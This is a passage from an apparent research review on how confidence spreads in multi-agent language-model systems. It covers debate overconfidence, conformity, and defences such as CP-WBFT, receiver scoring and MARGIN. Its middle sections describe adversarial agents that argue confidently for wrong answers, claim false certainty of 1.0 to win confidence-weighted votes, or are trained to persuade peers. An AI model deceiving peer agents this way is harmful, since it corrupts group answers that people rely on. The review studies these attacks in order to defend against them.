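An agent trained with honest peers learns that a high confidence score usually comes with a right answer. It may then trust a high score from a peer that never had this training and gives every answer a high score. Neither paper tests this. Zhu and colleagues' agents are all copies of one trained model, and Fan and colleagues' agents learn from the reports of the agents they later work with. Both teams acknowledge that they didn't study groups of different models.

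The count model shows why this could be a problem. Suppose belief in the correct answer is again 60% on ten counts. Four trained agents answer a hard question correctly but honestly state a confidence of 0.3, and a fifth, untrained agent answers incorrectly with a confidence of 1.0. The correct answer gets 1.2 of the 2.2 units of confidence, or 55%, so belief in it falls to 59.0% even though four of the five agents are right. If the fifth agent had also stated 0.3, belief would have risen to 62.6%.

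The closest evidence comes from another test by Fan and colleagues, which replaced the first agent's confidence with random numbers. In mathematics, accuracy fell to 73.1%, compared with 77.4% when they hid the confidence. The reviewer managed fairly well without a confidence number but still relied on a meaningless one. However, random numbers differ from consistent overconfidence. In handoff and fusion, they also did hardly more harm than hiding the confidence.

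Training with helpful peers can also create too much trust when no one shares confidence. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer questions after seeing answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 3B reached 73.0% accuracy, but this fell to 5.4% when both peers were wrong at test time. The same model scored 51.4% without this training or any peers. When the peers' reasoning was also visible, accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 48.7%.

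One safeguard is for agents to judge their peers' answers themselves instead of accepting the stated confidence. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) tested this with groups of eight agents, four of which submitted the same wrong answer with a claimed confidence of 0.99. Group accuracy fell to 0.7% or less. When the agents rescored every solution with their own trained scorer and accepted a revision only if it scored higher than the original, accuracy was 34% to 51% across the three models tested, compared with 51% to 69% without the attack. The false confidence wasn't the only cause of the collapse, because the accuracy of an unweighted majority vote also fell to zero when four agents gave the same wrong answer.

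## Debates in which honest agents grow too sure of wrong answers

A group can become confident in a wrong answer even if none of its agents is trying to mislead the others. Agents often state higher confidence after a discussion than before it, whether or not they are right, and unsure agents tend to adopt their peers' answers.

### Two sides that both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. In each debate, the researchers told one model to argue for a policy proposal, such as a single carbon market for the G20 countries, and another to argue against it. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The opponent didn't see this number, so a model had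 nothing to gain by bluffing.

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should sum to 100%. A higher total shows overconfidence whoever won, which is useful because the AI judges in this study were unreliable. They were unanimous in only 38% of debates, and they chose the side arguing against the proposal 72% of the time. Even if that side had an advantage, the other side should have lowered its estimate to match, and the average should still have been 50%.

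| Debate between | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that saw each other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides of a debate to be more than 75% sure of winning. That is slightly too strong, because each model gave its estimate before reading the opponent's speech from the same round, and two calibrated forecasters with different information can occasionally both be that sure. But this can't happen in more than a third of debates. When both sides are that sure, one is right and the other is wrong. Calibration requires at least three right claims for every wrong one,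 so for each such debate there must be at least two others in which only the winner was that sure. Both sides were that sure in far more than a third of the debates between different models.

In the self-debates, the prompt told each model that its opponent was an identical, equally competent copy. The models still put their chance of winning at 64% at the start and 75% at the end. Telling them that their chance was exactly 50% corrected the average opening estimate, but confidence still rose by 7 points, mostly between the opening and the rebuttal. A calibrated forecaster's estimate can rise in a particular debate, but not on average across both sides, because every argument that helps one side hurts the other.

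The rise in confidence varied between models. In debates against other models, confidence rose from 67.5% to 88.3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B but stayed at about 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Part of the rise may come from the prompts. Each model had to explain in its rebuttal why its side was winning, and it gave its next estimate right after writing that speech. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to also consider why the opponent could win, confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when it was really another copy of itself, also reduced the rise, from 11.1 points to 6.7. Models seem to write a one-sided case and then rate their chances largely on its strength.

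### Confidence in a factual answer

Confidence in winning a debate is different from confidence that an answer is true. The policy proposals had no answer key, the models couldn't change sides, and the result depended on what a judge would find persuasive. In a debate about a factual question, an agent can switch to its opponent's answer, and two agents that agree can both be 90% sure without contradiction. The study is good evidence that models don't allow enough for opposing arguments while they defend an assigned position, but it doesn't establish that their confidence in factual answers rises in the same way.

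*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* provides more direct evidence. It tested groups of three to seven open models on tasks that included medical, financial and general knowledge questions. Agents first answered alone, then read their peers' answers, confidences and explanations, and could revise for up to five rounds in all. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

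| Average stated confidence | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 87.6 | 78.9 |
| Change | +5.54 | +10.49 |
| Final round | 93.1 | 89.3 |

Confidence rose more in the wrong discussions than in the right ones, but it also started lower and had more room to rise. It covered 50% of the remaining distance to 100 in the wrong discussions and 45% in the right ones. Both figures are consistent with discussion moving agents about halfway to certainty, whether the answer is right or wrong.

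The practical damage is the same either way. Discussion narrowed the gap in average confidence between right and wrong groups from 8.7 points to 3.8. Suppose a system accepts any answer with an average confidence of 85 or more and sends the rest to a person. It would have sent the typical wrong group's answer to a person before discussion, but accepted it afterwards.

A method that weights answers by confidence stated after discussion also loses information. On a two-way question, the log-odds rule gives an agent at 87.6% about 1.5 times the weight of one at 78.9%, but an agent at 93.1% only 1.2 times the weight of one at 89.3%. These ratios are a rough guide, since the averages come from different discussions and a vote compares agents within one. The paper doesn't report whether the right agents in a divided group are surer than the wrong ones, which is what matters for a vote.

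Going back to the confidence that agents stated before the discussion works only for agents that kept their answers. An agent that switched gave its first confidence to a different answer, so it has no independent confidence in the new one.

In the same experiments, discussion improved the answers overall, though it made the confidence attached to them less informative. Outside the coding tasks, it turned a wrong initial majority into a right final answer in 20.7% of runs and did the reverse in 3.6%. On a set of ethics questions, however, it spoiled far more answers than it corrected.

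Debate doesn't always raise confidence, though. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of model judges followed a debate between others, and their average confidence fell by 3.3 to 4.7 points in all seven arrangements. One plausible reason is that the judges had no earlier speeches of their own to defend. They regained some confidence when they then deliberated among themselves. After deliberation, confidence in single-model panels was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.44 and 0.48). In panels of different models, confidence kept some of its ability to tell them apart.

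### Which agents give way

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied agents that receive a peer's answer. They asked GPT-4o-mini multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability it gave each option, and then told it that a peer had chosen a particular option. The agent's self-confidence was the probability it had given its own answer, and its "perceived confidence" was the probability it had given the peer's answer. The peer never stated a confidence.

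The researchers varied perceived confidence by choosing which option the peer supported:

| The peer's answer | Share of answers the agent changed |
|---|---|
| The same as the agent's | 3% |
| The agent's second choice | 48% |
| Drawn at random from the agent's own probabilities | 33% |
| The option the agent thought least likely | 29% |

Agents switched most often when their self-confidence was low and their perceived confidence in the peer was high. This is less irrational than the title suggests, because an agent needs less evidence to switch when it considers the two answers closer in probability. If it gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the peer's 0.4, a switch is justified when the evidence favours the peer by just over 1.25 to 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the evidence must favour the peer by more than 18 to 1. The 29% in the last row is harder to defend, since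 in those cases a bare statement from one unknown peer made the agent drop its answer for another.

When the peer supported the agent's second choice, accuracy on factual questions fell from 49% to 45%. Some loss was built into the design, because an agent's second choice is usually right less often than its first and the simulated peer had no information of its own. The experiment therefore measures how readily agents follow such a peer, and they did so about half the time.

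Cho and colleagues also varied how the peer was described, which is closer to varying how sure it sounds. These descriptions had smaller effects. Agents changed 51% of their answers when the peer was described as having a graduate degree and 46% when it was described as having a high school diploma. They changed 55% when it was described as an expert in the question's field and 48% when its expertise was in another field. Instructions to be agreeable or stubborn made no difference on factual questions.

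None of this shows that a higher stated number makes a listener switch, since the peers never stated one.

Deferring to another agent can also improve accuracy. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025), two reasoning models debated yes/no questions about cause and effect whenever their answers differed. Each model read the other's explanation and could then keep or change its answer. One model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% and the other's from 84.2% to 89.4%.

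### Labels of authority

A job title can sway an agent much as a claim of confidence can, and it gives the agent just as little information about the question. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and let the models revise their own answers. Some peers had labels such as "team leader" or "research director".

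In one experiment, the labelled peers all supported one answer and the unlabelled peers all supported another. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, the models became more likely to switch to their answer, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Whether the answer was right therefore made little difference.

Labels explain only part of this increase, and agreement among peers matters much more. There were six peers in total, so going from one labelled peer to five also turned a minority of one into a majority of five. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of a label more cleanly in another experiment, where the peers were divided and only one was labelled. Models abandoned a right answer 20.6% of the time with the label and 15.6% without it, and corrected a wrong answer 30.4% of the time with the label and 32.7% without it.

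When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned a right answer 62.9% of the time, 47 points more than when the peers were divided. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected a wrong one 51.5% of the time, only 19 points more than with divided peers. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Three of the six divided peers already supported the right answer, so making all the peers wrong was a bigger change than making them all right. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder.

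### How one mistake becomes two votes

Put together, these findings suggest how a group of honest agents can go wrong:

1. **One agent is sure and wrong.** Researchers have measured this many times in models that answer alone.
2. **A less sure peer adopts its answer.** Cho and colleagues measured that less sure agents switch more often. That the first agent's stated confidence causes the switch is an inference.
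3. **The peer becomes more confident.** The evidence on this step is mixed. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, confidence rose by 7.4 points after agents switched in discussions that ended wrong, and by 10.6 in discussions that ended right. In the experiments of Qu and colleagues, confidence fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale when models gave up a right answer to follow six wrong peers. Their peers gave no reasons, which may explain the difference.
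4. **The vote counts both agents as independent support.** This follows from the voting rules, because neither the sum rule nor the log-odds rule checks where an answer came from.

None of these experiments follows a single answer through all four steps, so the complete sequence is an inference.

For example, suppose one agent wrongly answers No to a two-way question with a confidence of 0.9, while two others correctly answer Yes with 0.75 and 0.8. Yes wins under both the sum rule and the log-odds rule. If the three agents are calibrated and independent, Yes is 57% likely to be right. Now the agent at 0.75 reads the discussion, switches to No and raises its confidence to 0.82. No wins by 1.72 to 0.8 under the sum rule and by 3.71 to 1.39 under the log-odds rule, which now implies that No is 91% likely to be right. If the agent switched only because its peer sounded sure, the group has no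 new evidence, and Yes is still 57% likely to be right.

Agreement after discussion can be a poor sign that an answer is right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied groups of agents in which the majority was wrong at the start. After a debate, all the agents agreed on that wrong answer 76% of the time, in both Qwen and Llama groups. When the agents instead reconsidered their answers alone, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama. Much of the false agreement would therefore have arisen without debate, because the agents tend to make the same mistakes, but debate raised the rate by 22 percentage points with Qwen and 33 with Llama.

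Right answers also get lost during debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of a small model debated hard questions, and in the worst case agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 85.5% of the time. Conformity was high even when each agent could see only two peers. In one setting, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was 32 percentage points higher than the share the group's vote got right.

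Getting agents to switch answers less often does not necessarily prevent agreement on wrong answers. Cho and colleagues tested groups of five agents on questions the model was unsure about, and compared two ways of presenting the peers' answers. In the first, peers were described as having a high school diploma and gave no reasons, and answers that agreed with the agent's own came first. Agents changed 36% of their answers, and 53% of the questions ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. In the second, peers were described as having graduate degrees and gave reasons, and the disagreeing answers came first. Agents changed 63% of their answers, but only 25% of the questions ended in unanimous error, and the share with a unanimous right answer rose from 16% to 29%. The researchers changed three things at once, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the reasons, but only the reasons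 could have given the agents information about the question.

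## Groups that contain one confident adversarial agent

An adversarial agent tries to make the group answer wrongly, and it has three ways to do so. It can attach a false confidence number to its answer, which works if a program uses that number to weight votes or choose between answers. It can write in a confident tone, which works if its peers or a judge trust confident-sounding answers. Or it can give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, which works if readers can't find the flaw. A defence against one of these may not stop the others. For example, capping confidence numbers doesn't make an argument less persuasive. Most experiments combine the last two, which makes it hard to tell which one misled the group.

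### One adversary in a debate

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports early tests in which one agent argued for wrong answers. In one test, two honest copies of Qwen 1.5 14B debated with an adversarial third copy. Between the first and third rounds, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 64.6% to 44.7% on MMLU and from 38.0% to 23.6% on medical exam questions.

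Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, compared how much an adversarial agent harms a group with how much an honest agent in the same position helps it. Their debates had three agents and five rounds, including a first round in which the agents answered separately.

In the main experiment, two of the three agents were copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The third was either another copy of Llama, an honest agent built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, or an adversarial agent built on gpt-oss-120b. The adversary received a plausible wrong answer to each question and argued for it briefly and without hedging. The agents exchanged no confidence numbers, so the experiment tested the combined effect of confident prose and argument.

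Nilayam and colleagues use two measures. The harmful-revision rate is the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer:

$$\text{harmful-revision rate} = \frac{\text{changes that end in a wrong answer}}{\text{all changes of answer}}$$

The measure includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which do not lower accuracy. The researchers take it at the first revision, when the agents have read their peers' answers only once.

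The flip rate covers the whole debate. Let $C_0$ be the set of questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at the start, and $C_F$ the questions in that set that they all still answered correctly at the end:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{|C_0| - |C_F|}{|C_0|}$$

The table shows the results for the two Llama agents on hard competition mathematics. In all three groups, they began with about 44% of their answers right.

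| Third agent | Changed to a right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 1.3% | 11.0% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 27.3% | 14.8% | 35% | 71% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 4.4% | 39.8% | 90% | 22% |

The second and third columns are shares of all answers at the first revision. Three identical agents rarely changed their answers, and when they did, the new answer was usually wrong. An honest peer made them change far more often, mostly for the better, while an adversarial peer made them change just as often but almost always for the worse.

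With the adversary in place of a third Llama, final accuracy was 20 points lower and the number of harmful changes nearly quadrupled. The harmful-revision rate was only slightly higher (90% against 89%), but it had little room to rise because it was already close to its ceiling with three identical agents. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that the adversary did its damage mainly by destroying the gain an honest peer would have brought, but this understates the harm it did.

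Nilayam and colleagues ask how likely an unknown peer must be to be adversarial before a group is better off without it. The answer depends on the choice of measure. If an honest peer improves a measure by $b$ and an adversarial one worsens it by $d$, the break-even probability is $b/(b+d)$. Their paper calculates this probability from the harmful-revision rate, and the last column of this table gives the value calculated from final accuracy.

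| Honest agents | Final accuracy with an identical, honest or adversarial third agent | Break-even, harmful revisions | Break-even, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 41.8%, 71.1%, 21.8% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8%, 81.4%, 74.5% | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 40.1%, 43.7%, 33.2% | 77% | 34% |

A group judged by the first measure should accept almost any peer, but the smallest models, if judged by final accuracy, should refuse a peer that has more than about a one-in-three chance of being adversarial.

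The adversary had much less effect on GPT-4.1. The harmful-revision rate was 74% with three identical agents, 59% with an honest peer and 76% with an adversarial one, and the adversary barely reduced final accuracy. Perhaps GPT-4.1 was better at checking a peer's mathematics, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

### An honest peer as protection

Nilayam and colleagues also tested groups of two honest agents and one adversary, all built on the same model. They then replaced one of the honest agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the flip rates.

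| Honest agents | No adversary | With an adversary | With an adversary and an honest gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

An adversary doesn't need to be a stronger model than its victims. In the first row, a Llama adversary more than doubled the flip rate of other Llama agents.

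The drop from 31% to 6% partly reflects a change in who counts. A question adds to the flip rate if any honest agent loses the right answer, and after the replacement gpt-oss-120b is one of the two honest agents. Suppose it never lost a right answer and had no influence on the remaining Llama. The flip rate would still fall to about 17% if the two Llama agents had been losing answers independently, and by less if they tended to lose the same ones. The measured 6% is well below that, so the remaining Llama probably did become harder to mislead. (The comparison is rough, because the two groups didn't start with the same set of correctly answered questions.)

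The paper attributes this protection to the honest peer coming from a different model family. But gpt-oss-120b also appears to be much more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B on these problems, and the experiments don't include an equally accurate peer from another family or a more accurate one from the same family. Choosing a more accurate peer is therefore safer than assuming that any different model will provide this protection.

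### Whether the wording matters

To separate confident prose from good arguments, one could keep the wrong answer fixed and vary only the adversary's message. Nilayam and colleagues did this on 100 hard mathematics problems, with two honest GPT-4.1 agents and a GPT-4.1 adversary:

| Adversary's message | Flip rate | Harmful-revision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 7.5% | 75.0% |
| Wrong answer, confidently asserted | 5.4% | 83.9% |
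| Wrong answer with brief reasons | 5.8% | 68.6% |
| Wrong answer with a long false derivation | 10.0% | 67.6% |

They found no consistent trend and suggest that the presence of a peer committed to a wrong answer matters more than the quality of its argument. That may be right, but GPT-4.1 agents are a poor test of it. Their flip rate on such problems was 8.7% with no adversary, so none of the four messages clearly did harm. The same test on the Llama agents, which an adversary damaged badly, would have been much more informative.

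Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied tone using TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One agent received the true answer and explained it neutrally, while another received a false answer and defended it forcefully, with no sign of doubt. A third agent, the judge, read both arguments in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles, and the researchers repeated the test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and word limits from 30 to 300.

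The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna add a version weighted by the judge's confidence $c_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the judge picked the false answer to question $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The score $c_i$ is the stated rating, as a fraction of 5, multiplied by a probability-based confidence. A judge that rates its confidence 4 out of 5 and has a probability-based confidence of 0.92 gets 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

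The weighted rate is meant to measure how strongly the judge believes the falsehoods it accepts, but it does so only relative to the judge's confidence in its right choices. Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 30 of 100 questions. If its confidence is the same on every question, the weighted rate is 30%, whether that confidence is 0.4 or 0.8. If its confidence is 0.4 in its wrong choices and 0.8 in its right ones, the rate falls to 18%. The measure therefore rewards a judge for being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, but it does not detect general overconfidence.

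All five judges accepted some false answers that were argued forcefully, often with high confidence. For most models, the rate of these errors, weighted by confidence, was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, which gave the highest written confidence ratings when it was wrong. Most models did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on those the dataset labels adversarial. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that judges may be less cautious with ordinary questions.

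These results show that a forceful false answer can beat a neutral true one. It is unclear how much the tone contributed, because the researchers didn't run a control that pitted a neutral false answer against a neutral true one. Many of the false answers are popular misconceptions that a small model might choose regardless of how an agent presents them. The confidence in this study is also the judge's own. The adversary sounded certain but gave no numerical confidence that a program could use.

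### A defence that reads the model's internal state

Because an agent's words can mislead, a group could try to measure its confidence without relying on them. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence of this kind called CP-WBFT, where BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance. In distributed computing, a component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including lie. Classical protocols can cope only if fewer than a third of the components are faulty, while the paper reports success with six faulty agents out of seven (85.7%).

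One version of the CP-WBFT defence estimates an agent's confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It averages one layer's activations over the words of the answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The probe was trained on answers known to be right or wrong, and it classified about 85% of answers to school mathematics problems correctly. A second version asks the agent for its confidence.

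Either way, the agents then go through two steps. First, each agent adopts the answer of a peer whose confidence is higher than its own. Then the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. If $A_a$ is the set of agents that support answer $a$, the group's answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{|A_a|}\sum_{i \in A_a} c_i$$

The number of supporters matters only in a tie. These are the results with six faulty agents out of seven, when every agent could read all the others:

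| Task and source of confidence | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, internal probe | 14.3% | 100% |
| School mathematics, stated confidence | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Safety questions, internal probe | 14.3% | 100% |
| Safety questions, stated confidence | 25.7% | 30.0% |

When the agents communicated only through a faulty agent at the centre, the probe version still chose the right answer for the group every time, but only 28.6% of the individual agents ended up right.

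The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Each task had just ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because a stronger model did well on them and a weaker one did badly. An initial accuracy of 14.3% is one in seven, so the good agent was right on every question and the six faulty ones were always wrong. The faulty agents were also copies of one model. In the paper's worked example, all six give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.005, while the right answer has a confidence of 0.656, so the group is in effect comparing only two answers.

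*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports an AUROC of about 0.91 for the mathematics probe. If a right answer outscored a wrong one 91% of the time, the group would get every question right in 39% of ten-question tests. The extended version also reports 100% accuracy with 14 faulty agents out of 15, but extra copies of a wrong answer don't change its average confidence, so the larger group makes the test only slightly harder, if at all.

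The faulty agents were weaker models, not adversarial ones. The probe tests used Llama 3 8B, and the tests of stated confidence used GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the extended version, they received the same neutral instructions as the good agent, including a request to assess their confidence honestly. None of them tried to control the confidence signal. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of all answers were right, so at least 65% of the faulty agents' answers must have been right.

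An adversarial agent can report any confidence score. Controlling the probe's output would be harder if the group runs the model itself and reads the activations directly. But the probe learned to recognize honest mistakes, and a model deliberately defending a false answer may be in a different internal state. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this case.

### A false 1.0 against a confidence rule

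Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version of CP-WBFT that uses stated confidence against adversarial agents that give wrong answers and always report a confidence of 1.0. Of the experiments in this area, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a false confidence score, because CP-WBFT chooses between answers by confidence and not by how convincing they are.

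Under this rule, honest agents have almost no chance against an adversary that claims full confidence. Suppose six honest agents say Yes with a confidence of 0.95 and an adversary says No with 1.0. In the first step, all six see a higher confidence than their own and switch to No. Even if they kept their answer, No would win the second step with an average confidence of 1.0, against 0.95 for Yes. The sum rule would pick Yes by 5.7 to 1.0. The log-odds rule would also pick Yes if the adversary claimed 0.999, by 17.7 to 6.9, but not if it claimed exactly 1.0. The averaging in the second step also allowed one right agent to beat six wrong ones in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

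In most of the tests by Lee and colleagues, the seven agents were four copies of a strong model, two honest copies of a weaker model, and one adversary. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in which every agent could read all the others. The competition test in the last row had four strong agents and three adversaries.

| Test and strong model | CP-WBFT | Receiver scoring |
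|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Qwen3 4B Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

In the last row, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem when they worked alone, so a plain majority vote among the seven agents would have been right every time. With CP-WBFT, the group was right only 10% of the time. This result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol is easy to persuade, because CP-WBFT itself favours the more confident answer.

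Honest agents can resist under this rule only by also claiming 1.0. The averages then tie, and the answer with more supporters wins. This probably explains why the group still chose some right answers, but it also means the rule protects the agents most willing to claim certainty. Once one adversary claims 1.0, extra adversaries do little further harm. On 30 hard mathematics problems, the group was right 33% of the time with one adversary, 43% with two and 60% with three. The improvement may be due to chance or to the extra adversaries replacing weak honest agents.

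Lee and colleagues didn't test an adversary that gave the same wrong answers with modest confidence, which would have measured exactly how much the false confidence mattered. They also didn't test the sum rule or the log-odds rule, and published experiments that set a single falsely certain agent against either rule are hard to find. For those rules, the argument against trusting a claim of certainty still rests mainly on arithmetic. Stan and Napoletano's track-record weights don't use such claims, and a later section covers their tests against persistent adversaries.

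### Scoring answers on arrival

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Lee and colleagues propose. Each agent ignores its peers' stated confidence and scores their answers itself. It then discards up to three answers that it scores below its own and uses the rest to revise its answer. An adversary therefore gains nothing by claiming a confidence of 1.0. With this remedy, the strong agents kept most of their accuracy.

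The protection depends on how well the agents judge answers. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, an honest agent that is too sure of its own mistake can give a correct answer a low score and discard it. The method also needs many model calls, 91 for seven agents over six rounds. On the competition problems in the last row, the group got 93% right, whereas a plain majority vote without discussion would have got 100%.

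Scoring answers on arrival is also much less effective against an adversary that argues well. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an agent to persuade others and placed it in a debate with three honest Qwen3.5 9B agents. The honest agents' accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. The older attack by Amayuelas and colleagues reduced it only to 57.8%. The trained adversary used both confident assertions and reasoning that seemed sound, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of argument either.

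Against the trained adversary, accuracy was 36.8% with the scoring method of Lee and colleagues and 32.3% with a version of CP-WBFT that takes confidence from token probabilities instead of the agent's own claims. Both methods helped, but the honest agents still lost about half their accuracy. Removing the stated number from the adversary's control stops the first kind of attack, but the adversary can still write a message that its readers believe.

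Training the honest agents worked much better. Ju and colleagues collected debates that included the adversary and trained the agents to prefer the answers they had given without it. Accuracy under attack rose to 68.8%, and the agents also resisted a persuader from earlier research that they had not encountered in training. Their accuracy without an attack was 71.3%, so the training didn't harm ordinary performance. But the adversary did not adapt to the retrained agents, so the result doesn't show how they would fare against one trained to defeat them.

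## MARGIN: correcting each agent's confidence by its recent accuracy

A correction fitted once, as in ConfMAD, goes out of date when the questions or the agents change. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes one that keeps updating during use. The agents answer without debating. A coordinating program collects their answers and confidences, picks an answer by weighted vote, and later receives feedback on which agents were right. The method needs no access to the models' internals and no separate set of questions for fitting. Armstrong, of Ericsson, published the paper in May 2026 and substantially revised its experiments in October.

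### The running correction

The coordinator divides confidence into three bands: below 1/3, from 1/3 to below 2/3, and 2/3 or more. For each agent and each band it keeps two running averages, the agent's accuracy $a$ and its stated confidence $\bar c$. When an agent states confidence $c$ and its answer turns out right ($z = 1$) or wrong ($z = 0$), the coordinator updates the averages for the band that contains $c$:

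$$a \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha z, \qquad \bar c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar c + \alpha c$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.04, so each new answer gets 4% of the weight and older answers gradually fade. The correction factor for the band is the ratio of the two averages:

$$\gamma = \frac{a}{\bar c}$$

In Armstrong's example, an agent is right 60% of the time when its confidence averages 0.90. Its correction factor is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, so a stated confidence of 0.90 in its next answer counts as 0.60. If that answer is right, the accuracy average rises to 0.616 and the factor to 0.68. If it is wrong, they fall to 0.576 and 0.64.

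Some bands fill slowly, and a ratio based on a few answers is unreliable. MARGIN therefore blends it with a factor $\gamma_{\text{all}}$ computed from all of the agent's answers. After $n$ answers in the band, the factor it uses is

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{n+100}\,\gamma + \frac{100}{n+100}\,\gamma_{\text{all}}$$

With 25 answers in a band, the band's own ratio gets a fifth of the weight, and with 100 it gets half.

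The coordinator multiplies each stated confidence by the agent's factor and caps the result at 1. It then applies the sum rule, adding up the corrected confidences for each answer. Suppose the agent in the example says No at 0.90 and a second agent says Yes at 0.75. If the second agent has been right 80% of the time at an average confidence of 0.75, its factor is 1.07 and its vote counts as 0.80. Yes now wins by 0.80 to 0.60, although No would have won on the stated confidences.

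A short memory lets the correction follow changes in an agent's accuracy, but with a lag. If accuracy drops from 90% to 30%, the agent's average should be about 52% after 25 more answers in the band, 38% after 50 and 31% after 100. A short memory also makes the average noisier. For an agent whose true accuracy is a steady 80%, the average fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

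### Why MARGIN doesn't punish mistakes faster

Reputation systems often lower an agent's score quickly after a failure and raise it slowly after a success, to deter cheating. Armstrong proves that this makes the accuracy estimate wrong if an agent's accuracy is constant and its answers are independent. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy, and let the learning rate be $\alpha_+$ after a success and $\alpha_-$ after a failure. A success moves the estimate up by $\alpha_+(1-a)$ and a failure moves it down by $\alpha_- a$. On average the estimate settles where the two movements balance:

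$$\theta\,\alpha_+(1-a) = (1-\theta)\,\alpha_-\,a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{\alpha_+\theta}{\alpha_+\theta + \alpha_-(1-\theta)}$$

Unless the agent is always right or always wrong, this equals $\theta$ only if the two rates are the same. If the true accuracy is 0.8 and the coordinator learns twice as fast from failures as from successes, the estimate settles at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. The agent's true odds of being right are 4 to 1, and the estimate halves them to 2 to 1.

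The experiments show the same effect. On a programming test where the models were usually right, rates of 0.02 for successes and 0.08 for failures raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.029 to 0.274. The formula predicts roughly this increase, since rates in this proportion turn a true 0.8 into 0.5.

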